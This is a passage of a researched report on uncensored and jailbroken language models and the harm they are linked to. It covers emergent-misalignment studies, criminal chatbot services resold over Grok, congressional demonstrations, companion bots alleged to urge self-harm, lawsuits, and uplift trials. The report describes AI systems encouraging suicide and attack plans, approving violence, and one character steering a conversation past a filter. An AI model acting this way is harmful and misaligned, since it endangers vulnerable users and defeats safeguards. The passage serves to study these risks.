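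The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o (one without trained refusals) on 44 prompts, most of which contain no harmful request. One is a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another is a message from a bored user. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

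The helpful-only model scored 7%. Its bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, and it showed no general tendency towards malice, but one of those areas was suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A low average is not very reassuring in that case, because a person in distress may not be asking for anything harmful, and a single answer could badly hurt them.

Wang and colleagues made models give malicious answers on many topics by training them on bad advice. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in one field, such as car maintenance. When they then asked it an unrelated question, how to make money quickly, it suggested robbery and fraud. The effect was about as strong in the helpful-only version as in the one with safety training. In a second experiment, they trained a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers, and the effect was noticeably stronger in the helpful-only version.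 The lack of safety training did not cause the malicious answers in either experiment, but it seems to have made the model more susceptible in the second.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code produced stereotypes, discriminatory content, incitement to violence and hazardous advice. In an example from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a user fed up with their husband asked for advice, and a model trained on bad medical advice recommended stealing from him.

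Removing refusals is different because it needn't teach the model anything false or cruel. A model uncensored that way should mostly behave like the original until someone asks for something the original would refuse. But some publishers of uncensored models also train them on new material, and users may not know what it contains. If it included enough bad advice, the model could make harmful suggestions without being asked, as well as on request. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse this effect, though someone would first have to notice the problem.

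A helpful-only model is also only a stand-in for the altered models that people download. OpenAI built a large, capable one without refusals from the start. The clumsier alterations in Halloran's tests produced misinformation that no user had asked for, by adding factual errors to summaries of council meetings.

Ordinary models also produce some unrequested harm. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports that five unaltered models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave inappropriate responses in 10% to 16% of about 100 companionship conversations each. Those rates are higher than the helpful-only model's 7%, but the two studies used different conversations and definitions of a bad answer. To measure how much unrequested harm comes from removing refusals, researchers would have to run the same everyday conversations through a model before and after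 the change.

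## Crime: how uncensored models are sold and used

Uncensored models are free to download, yet some criminals pay for access to them. Since 2023, a market has grown on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram, where sellers offer chatbots that supposedly answer anything. Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from security companies, which read the forums and sometimes test the services. These companies also sell protection against cybercrime, and their reports often rely almost entirely on the sellers' own advertisements.

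### How a criminal service works

A typical service runs a language model behind a website or Telegram bot, where customers type requests and pay, often in cryptocurrency. The seller adds hidden instructions to each request that set the character the model plays and how freely it answers.

The seller may run an altered open-weight model on a server. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, described a platform of this kind that put several uncensored models behind one interface, with separate models for writing code, summarising and translating documents, and reading images. The seller can also forward each request to an ordinary commercial chatbot with instructions meant to jailbreak it, and the customer sees the same chat window in both cases.

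Sellers package these services much like ordinary business software. Rapid7, another security company, reports that by early 2026 the usual terms included subscriptions, private support channels and promises of privacy. Prices vary widely. Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8* describes a service that offered 50 free queries and then charged from $8 a month. Greig's *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (2026) reports that EvilTokens charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month.

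Buyers mostly get help with work that criminals already do. A fraudster has to write in the victims' language, keep up a false identity and try new messages when the old ones stop working. In the forum posts that Sophos, a British security company, collected for *AI in the underground*, people described using AI for all three. Sellers also advertised voice bots for telephone fraud. The services offer to write and correct code for hacking, and some help afterwards. EvilTokens, for example, analysed hacked inboxes and suggested how to make money from them.

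Some advertised features have little to do with the language model. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* found that sellers were connecting their models to other programs that send bulk email, scan websites for weaknesses or check stolen card numbers. Ordinary software can do those jobs, so they don't depend on removing a model's refusals.

### From WormGPT to a service of 2026

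WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023, was one of the first criminal chatbots to become widely known. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it reportedly ran on an open model with six billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its creator claimed to have retrained the model on malware and other criminal material, and charged tens to hundreds of euros a month. Researchers who tried it got fluent emails like those fraudsters use to impersonate company executives. The creator closed the service within months, blaming bad publicity.

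Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* describes many criminals on forums who doubted that WormGPT and similar services were very useful, at a time when the press was worried about malware that could rewrite itself.

Around the end of September 2025, someone began advertising a new service under the WormGPT name for $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access. Its sellers won't say whether it uses a retrained model or a jailbroken one. When Unit 42 asked for a program that would lock the PDF files on a Windows computer, the service wrote one and also produced a ransom note. Unit 42 calls the program functional but rudimentary. The service's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, who may not all have paid for the product.

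On 24 August 2026, Sophos researchers spotted an advertisement for a similar service on a hacking forum (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). The account that posted it was four months old and had made 21 posts. The advertisement promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" from the seller's own model, which supposedly had 120 billion parameters.

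The forum advertisement listed three subscriptions, at $35, $55 and $75 a month. Customers with bigger budgets could also order a private model trained on their own data. The service's website gave the subscriptions different names and lower prices, from $22 to about $47, and didn't mention the private model. Sophos could not explain the difference.

Sophos could not verify the seller's claims about the model either. Its researchers thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Alibaba's Qwen. They added that training a new model takes so much expertise, data and computing power that a criminal who claims to have done it has probably adapted someone else's.

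The researchers then tested the cheapest subscription by asking for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The service explained in Russian how such a program works and supplied the code. This is good evidence that the service answers plain requests for malware. But Sophos didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works, and a jailbroken commercial chatbot might have given the same answer. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* argues that the missing restrictions lower the technical barrier to cybercrime, which is plausible, but one untested program is weak evidence for it.

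Sellers' prices and promises have changed little since 2023, but the models probably have, since a seller today can start from a far more capable open-weight model than the one reportedly behind the original WormGPT. This seller also made a new argument by advertising the service as a replacement for jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Claude, which the providers can block.

### Sellers who don't have an uncensored model

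Leaked code showed that one seller had invented most of its claims. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes research by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers found that the service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. The advertisements promised viruses that change their own form and automatic scanning of computers, but neither feature existed. The service mainly retold public articles about cybersecurity. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

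Other sellers resell commercial chatbots. In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown analyzed a website advertising "no filters, no guardrails" for up to $99 a month. The seller told other criminals that the service was not a jailbreak of someone else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the site's code named Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as its main engine. The code also listed models from Meta and Mistral, reached through an intermediary, and Anthropic's Claude.

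The evidence is stronger for Grok than for Claude. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked, whereas Claude appeared only in the code, with no sign of how the seller had got access. ThreatDown acknowledges that a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, because the seller can tell it what to answer. The code is stronger evidence. According to SiliconANGLE, neither model company has said publicly whether it acted against the accounts involved.

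The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier tool, advertised on a forum in February 2025, that also seemed to be Grok with added instructions. Red Sky Alliance, summarising work by the security company Trellix, reports that Trellix could not determine whether one 2026 service used an altered model or somebody else's chatbot.

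How these services can be stopped depends on whether the seller resells a commercial model or runs an altered one. If the seller relies on Grok, xAI can close the account, and the service loses its model at least until the seller opens another account. No AI company can cut off a seller who runs an altered model on a private server, but the police can still seize the server or arrest the seller. Harm from a resold chatbot is a failure of the commercial model's safeguards, so it shouldn't count as harm from uncensored models.

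Rapid7 concludes that many services are short-lived, deceptive or old products with new names, but that demand for them is real. Much of that demand goes to other models. ReliaQuest reviewed forum discussions and found that most criminals were misusing or jailbreaking mainstream models, or moving to uncensored open-weight ones, rather than trying to build their own AI systems. Sophos saw sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared or brokered accounts.

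People who use uncensored models often complain about them. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes forum users objecting that altered models refer to software that doesn't exist and write code that won't compile. Halloran found in tests that altering a model clumsily can badly damage its accuracy, which may partly explain these errors. Ordinary models also invent things, so the complaints aren't enough to determine how much of the trouble comes from the alteration.

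### Tracing the models to the services

Most of these reports start from an advertisement and try to work out what is behind it. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead started by looking for uncensored models on the largest site for sharing AI models, then searched for services that used them.

The site held more than 700,000 models, too many to install and test one by one. Many of their pages have little information about safeguards, but a model's page often lists the older model it was built from and the data used to train it. The team used this information because a model is probably uncensored if it was built from an uncensored model or trained on data with the refusals removed.

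The team collected 17,104 candidate models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. From the models' descriptions, they labelled 1,218 as uncensored and another 1,218 as having safety training. They then linked the models and 1,309 sets of training data in a network and trained a program to infer a model's label from its description and the items linked to it. On labelled models left out of its training, the program was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. It classed 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

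The 99% figure measures agreement with what developers wrote about their models, which may not match how the models behave. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested 84 of the models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as safety-trained on 55 harmful requests. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, and the safety-trained models answered 23%. The researchers report that this confirmed all 84 as uncensored, but an average of 69% means that many of them still refused some requests.

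The total of 11,598 also overstates the variety of models. About three-quarters are copies of other models, compressed to take up less memory, which leaves roughly 3,000 others. Some of the models on the list never had refusals to remove. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from Mistral, and nobody knows how many of those downloads involved harmful content. However, Lin and colleagues regard their count as a minimum, because the search covered only one site and would have missed models with misleading descriptions.

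The team then looked for the models in use on 188 websites, picked from directories of AI products, that appeared to offer uncensored text. They identified the models behind 65 of the sites, and 52 of those offered at least one model from the list. They established this by monitoring network traffic for more than half of the 52, and from settings pages and users' discussions for the rest. The traffic is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what the sites or their users say.

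Only ten of the 52 websites offered help with hacking or malicious code, while 37 offered erotic role-play. Lin and colleagues class both as malicious, though erotic role-play between adults is lawful in many countries. At least one of the ten came from a company that builds models for offensive cybersecurity, a field that includes testers whom businesses hire to attack their own systems. Of the 52 websites, 71% offered safety-trained or closed models as well as uncensored ones, so a harmful answer from one of these sites could have come from either kind.

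One role-play service, which had over 14,000 active users, has a more direct link to serious crime. Lin and colleagues cite press reports that it hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users got around the rules. Discussions among its users showed that it had renamed two altered open-weight models, which hid their origins.

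The evidence from criminal forums is more limited. The team collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that mentioned models on its list. About 20 promoted services, and in the others experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative. For some services, including WormGPT, the only evidence of which model they used was the seller's advertisement.

The study provides good evidence that uncensored models power commercial services, some of which offer help with hacking. It did not include a search for victims, so it can't show that any of the models contributed to a particular fraud or break-in.

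### Attacks linked to an uncensored model

Very few public reports from 2025 and 2026 link a particular attack to an uncensored model. The clearest example is in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. The company's researchers collected records that AI tools had left on the computers of people who used the tools for attacks, including logs of their prompts.

One Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused to help, and after a long time trying to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Once the method was settled, the attacker let the AI go through a list of targets on its own and write reports on what it found. In at least one case, it copied an app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users and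 several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

In this case the missing refusals clearly helped the attacker, at least to work faster. But most of the other people in the report used mainstream models, which usually complied with little resistance. This attacker might have succeeded with a different mainstream model.

In the same records, AI only partly made up for a lack of skill. Cisco Talos found beginners who had produced working attack tools but could barely fix or improve them. One mail operator with little programming experience relied on AI to build a system for sending and tracking bulk email, and much of the recorded work went into repairing faults the AI had introduced. Skilled attackers benefited far more from the same kind of help.

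Other documented cases involve commercial models or do not identify the model. Sophos found a forum administrator's account of an attack on Mexican government networks in which the attacker used Claude. The Russian researchers reviewed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks, including spying on targets, writing malicious code and extortion. In five of them, the AI worked entirely or almost entirely on its own, but some of those five were authorised searches for flaws or safety tests that went wrong. Kommersant does not report how many of the 55 involved uncensored models.

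In September 2026, Microsoft obtained a court order to take the AI service EvilTokens offline, and police in London arrested two men, whom Microsoft describes as alleged operators. Both were later free on bail while the investigation continued. Greig reports that the service helped customers break into accounts, among other things, but doesn't say which model it ran on. So even a successful case against a criminal AI service may not involve an uncensored model.

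The small number of known cases may partly reflect how investigators find them. The logs that Cisco Talos studied came largely from tools that use commercial models over the internet, and providers' account monitoring doesn't cover people who run uncensored models at home. It is rarely clear from a phishing email or malware which model wrote it, so criminals could be using uncensored models far more than the public record suggests, or hardly at all.

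## Violence and self-harm: users whom nobody stops

A refusal delays a fraudster, but it can do more for someone who is thinking about suicide or planning an attack, because that person may still be undecided. The refusal withholds information that could make the act easier, interrupts the person's train of thought, and may point to help, such as a crisis line.

Not every refusal offers guidance or support. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to extremist views. It separated replies that only objected to the user's message from replies that also offered detailed guidance or sources of support. Those that only objected averaged 145 words, and the others averaged 441. A curt refusal withholds the information, but it may leave a person in crisis no better off.

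An altered model usually does none of these things. The two that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with most or all of its requests. An altered model may also express approval of the user's plan. In the Combating Terrorism Center article on those tests, Adam Hadley argues that a model can help a would-be attacker without giving instructions, by easing doubts or taking the plan seriously. Hadley writes that these small pushes add up over a long conversation. The tests couldn't measure that effect because each consisted of one question and one answer.

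### The demonstrations in Congress

In 2026, members of the US Congress twice tried altered models. The models came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that receives funding from the Department of Homeland Security.

The first session took place behind closed doors on 22 April. According to NCITE (2026), lawmakers and students asked the models about attacks and explosives and got detailed answers. *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a news article reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, reports that the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

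NCITE also gave reporters a comparison of two models. Researchers had asked both to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. The model with safeguards refused, and the altered one produced step-by-step instructions.

NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers and eight students, who set up seven laptop stations in a House hearing room. According to NCITE, one congressional staff member obtained a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should."

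The two sessions are good evidence that altered models answer plain requests for help with violence, and that using one takes no skill. They are weak evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker, because neither account mentions anyone checking the plans. One lawmaker said the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb, but did not say whether the answer made sense.

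The "yes" in September came from a single conversation. Researchers would have to ask many times, in different words, to find out how often altered models produce answers that approve of violence. The April comparison is more useful because both models received the same request. But it is unclear from the article whether the altered model was a copy of the one that refused, so the two may have differed in other ways.

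### The cheerful tone

Samuel Hunter, one of the two scientists who lead this work at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement than the information. Hunter told NPR that some altered models have a "bubbly persona" and respond to a plan for a bomb as if it were a great idea. Hunter fears that such a model could lead someone with no other social connection further towards violence.

Hunter has spent years studying how terrorists might use AI, so this judgement deserves some weight. But it is based on observing the models rather than studying their users, and NPR cites no measurement of whether altered models encourage users more than the originals do.

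Companies train chatbots to be friendly and helpful, and removing the refusals leaves most of that training in place. An uncensored model may therefore respond to a plan for an attack in the same enthusiastic tone it would use for a birthday party plan.

Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot agreed about ten times as often as it objected. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o over concerns that its agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs. So the encouragement that worries Hunter probably comes both from the sycophancy most chatbots share and from the loss of the refusals that normally keep it from extending to violence.

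### A claim in a chat room

Evidence that a real extremist has used an uncensored model is much thinner. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* describes a post that researchers found in January 2026 in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS). In it, a user shared what looked like a conversation about the explosives needed to destroy a well-known American building, conducted with an AI service advertised as uncensored. The user also claimed that the paid version would explain how to make any explosive.

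The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups, tried the free version of the service on 12 January and could not get step-by-step instructions. The claim concerned the paid version, so this test doesn't disprove it. But the result suggests that the service is more restricted than its name implies, which is also common among chatbots sold to criminals.

The post is an unverified claim by an anonymous person who may have wanted to impress others or frighten outsiders. If it is genuine, it shows that an ISIS supporter asked an AI service about an attack. The report does not link the post to any actual plot.

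### How encouragement acts on an isolated user

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, give the fullest account of how encouragement might do harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded their research.

People who air a grievance to others often meet disagreement. In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is there to object, and the chatbot adapts to the user's views and mood. People also tend to credit a fluent program with understanding, even when they know that it only predicts text. A lonely user may therefore mistake its agreement for a friend's support. The belief behind the grievance grows a little more detailed with every exchange.

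The report's main example is the 2021 attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor. The attacker had long been attached to an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app, and came to believe that it was an angelic being. The chatbot kept affirming the attacker's fantasy, though it did not openly advocate terrorism. A single case can't show whether the attacker would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

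Two analysts tested the idea more systematically by posing as users with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant views. Some of these invented users were curious, some were already convinced and some wanted to act. The analysts held conversations of up to ten prompts with each of ten chatbots, collected 180 replies per chatbot and classified each reply by its main characteristic.

| Chatbot | Type | Agreed without challenge | Actively encouraged |
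|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 16% | 76% |
| Nomi | Companion | 49% | 5% or less |
| Replika | Companion | 42.5% | 5% or less |
| Gemini | General | 24% | 5% or less |
| Character.AI | Companion | 21% | 5% or less |
| Meta AI | General | 19% | None |
| DeepSeek, Grok | General | 3–7% | 5% or less |
| ChatGPT, Claude | General | 3–7% | None |

Arya, which belongs to the social network Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. For the other nine chatbots, about one reply in 30 was high-risk. Arya also shows signs of having been set up to promote a point of view. It often added conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned, and its few protective replies came mostly when the user brought up violence. A model that has only lost its refusals need not behave this way, so Arya's score isn't a reliable estimate of what any chatbot would do without safeguards.

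Two of the companions, Nomi and Replika, agreed without challenge far more often than most general chatbots. This may be partly because the analysts had configured the companions as loyal, "edgy" and "judgement-free" friends. But real users can choose similar settings, and a lonely person might well want a friend who doesn't judge.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average risk score of the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 as conversations went on. Their safeguards didn't become noticeably stronger as the users' views became more extreme. Both results suggest that single-question tests underestimate the danger to someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

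Most of the riskier replies endorsed a conspiracy theory, and few openly called for violence. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on whether such conversations lead to action. They also found that Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed conversations down and recognised where the user's thinking was heading, so a chatbot can evidently do more for a user at risk than refuse.

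### Companion and role-play chatbots

Lin and colleagues traced uncensored models to websites and found that some role-play services run on altered models. But the fullest public record of harm concerns Character.AI, which had its own models and some filters, so it is a case of weak safeguards rather than a strictly uncensored model.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users, and has more than 20 million users a month. A character's behaviour depends partly on the description its creator wrote. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an experiment by Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government. Hall talked to a character whose creator had described it as a senior ISIS commander, and it tried to recruit him. He was careful not to suggest that real terrorists were already recruiting this way.

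In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury, and drew minors into sexual conversations and role-play. It attributes these harms to inadequate content filters, missing parental controls and weak age checks.

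The company had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025. Kentucky argues that children could get around this by entering a false date of birth. In a reply quoted by WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station, the company promised to keep defending "our technology and our commitment to user safety".

The state disclosed more detail in October, in passages it had previously blacked out. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that chatbots sometimes advised users to harm or kill themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several examples, all from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user worried about their weight and recommended that they starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025,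 a user emailed the company's help centre to complain that a chatbot had mocked their mental health and urged them to kill themselves.

These are allegations, though the quoted messages make them more specific than most. The lawsuit doesn't give the ages of the people in the examples, although it states that some were children. It is also unclear what came before the quoted messages. Oberoi tried to get similar responses from the service and couldn't, which may mean the company's later changes worked.

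Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a commentary that draws on a court filing, describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. A chatbot character that claimed to be 21 took part in a sexual exchange with the supposed child. When the service's filter blocked one message, the character suggested moving to a private chat. One test can't show how often this happened, but it does show that a filter can block a message and still let the conversation continue, whereas a good refusal would have ended it.

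### What the courts have decided

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records (Moen, 2026). The only substantive ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, its founders and Google, which she brought after the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

The defendants argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech ruled out all of Garcia's claims, and that the app was not legally a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than about ideas expressed in it.

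The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and Garcia formally dropped the case in October. Three other families settled with the company. Moen could not find the terms of Garcia's settlement in the court record, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that their filing was a warning, not a formal objection.

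A new owner bought the platform for more than $32 million at an auction the company announced on 2 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said that user safety had remained a priority throughout and that the new owner would uphold the same standards.

### Chatbots with stronger safeguards

Families and states have brought similar complaints against the makers of mainstream chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death and that the number of such cases is growing. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and at least six more states sued it on 14 October. No court had ruled on any of the state suits by late October.

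Forty-two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others in December 2025 to demand better safeguards. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) cites self-harm and violence that followed conversations with chatbots.

Mainstream chatbots also feature in violent crimes. The suspected gunman in a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for an attack with ChatGPT beforehand, according to the Politico article about the April demonstration. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley's article doesn't say how many of those tools lacked safeguards. "Linked" is also a loose term, since some of these attackers would presumably have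 gone ahead without AI.

Missing refusals can't explain most of these cases, because the chatbots involved had them. Refusals were also unlikely to prevent some of the alleged failures, such as a chatbot agreeing too readily, over weeks of conversation, with a person in despair who never makes a harmful request. Weak age checks and characters designed to form attachments are also the company's choices, and a product could have both even if its model refused every harmful request.

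The public record also covers companies' chatbots better than altered models run at home. Kentucky could quote from an email to a company's help centre, but someone who runs an altered model at home has no company to complain to. Investigators can search a computer once they have seized it, so NCITE goes too far when it says that nobody, not even the police, can trace conversations with such a model. But they would normally search it only after a crime or a death, and would then have to recognise what they had found.

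The missing safeguard matters most when the user openly states a harmful purpose. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, which tested mainly unaltered models, compliance was 17% when the user declared an intention to cause harm and 42% when the user made the same request but claimed to be a researcher. Users who lie about their purpose already have a fair chance of getting an answer from an ordinary model, so an altered one adds less for them. But an ordinary model would usually refuse users who admit to wanting to hurt themselves or other people, and these may be the users who most need a refusal.

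## How much harm the missing safeguards add

If a fraudster uses an uncensored model to write an email that an ordinary chatbot would also have written, the missing refusals add nothing to the victim's loss. Marginal risk excludes such losses because, unlike the safety gap, it depends on what else was available to the user.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what exists without them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of their method. Researchers name a specific threat, assess the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, and then look for evidence that open models increase the risk. They also consider how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor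 and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk compared with closed models as unclear.

### A simple model

A rough formula shows what an estimate depends on:

added harm = users × share who attempt harm × (chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative) × loss per success

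Suppose a million people use an uncensored model and 100 of them try to do serious harm. If two would succeed with the best alternative and three succeed with the uncensored model, the model adds one success. The added harm could be a fraud costing $10,000 or a poisoning that kills 50 people. This difference in severity is why researchers worry about biological weapons even though very few people would try to make them.

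Restricting the model to specialists reduces both the number of users and the share who attempt harm. If 2,000 vetted people have access and one in 100,000 would misuse it, the same one-point difference adds 0.0002 successes, 5,000 times fewer than without the restriction. Most of that reduction comes from having 500 times fewer users, and the rest comes from vetting them. The restriction doesn't change an attempt's chance of success or the loss if it succeeds. A specialist who turned to crime might succeed more often than an amateur, and if the model leaked, more than 2,000 people could use it.

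A more capable model raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and perhaps also the loss, if people attempt more ambitious attacks. Suppose a better uncensored model raised the chance of success from 3% to 10%, while the chance with the alternative stayed at 2%. Among the original 100 people, the model would then add eight successes instead of one. But the alternatives improve too. If people could reach 9% by tricking a mainstream chatbot, the uncensored model would again add only one success.

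The formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people attempt harm. The encouragement that worries Samuel Hunter could increase that number. If the share who try doubled to two in 10,000, 200 people would try and six would succeed, so the model would add four successes. The formula also assumes one attempt per person, but a fraudster with automated software can make thousands.

Small increases can also add up over many releases. If a company compares each release only with the one before it, ten releases in a row might each look acceptable because each adds only one success. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the survey led by Bengio, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends deciding beforehand how much total risk is tolerable.

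### How much AI helps novices

The difference in the chance of success is the easiest term in the formula to test. In uplift studies, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do.

The most realistic study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

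AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

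So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The participants' records suggest that AI helped so little partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because much of the work depends on technique that is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial also spared participants some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a lab.

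On a computer, AI helped novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, and each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single longer task. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

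On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could out of the models, and more practised users might do better.

On one task in the trial, however, people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it (0.53 against 0.58). Everyone who attempted this task received the scientific paper on which it was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. Mistakes in running the task make the result less reliable.

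The two trials are compatible. Models in 2025 answered biology questions well but did much less to help beginners do the work by hand. Wallace and colleagues had found a similar gap between written answers and practical troubleshooting in OpenAI's open-weight model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Amazon, which tested planning. The 527 participants, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject, wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some had a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group each came from.

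The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet in each of the four fields, experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the assisted plans contained instruction of at least expert quality. A model can evidently give expert-sounding help without making the user's plan much better than a search engine would. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

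### How quickly the results go out of date

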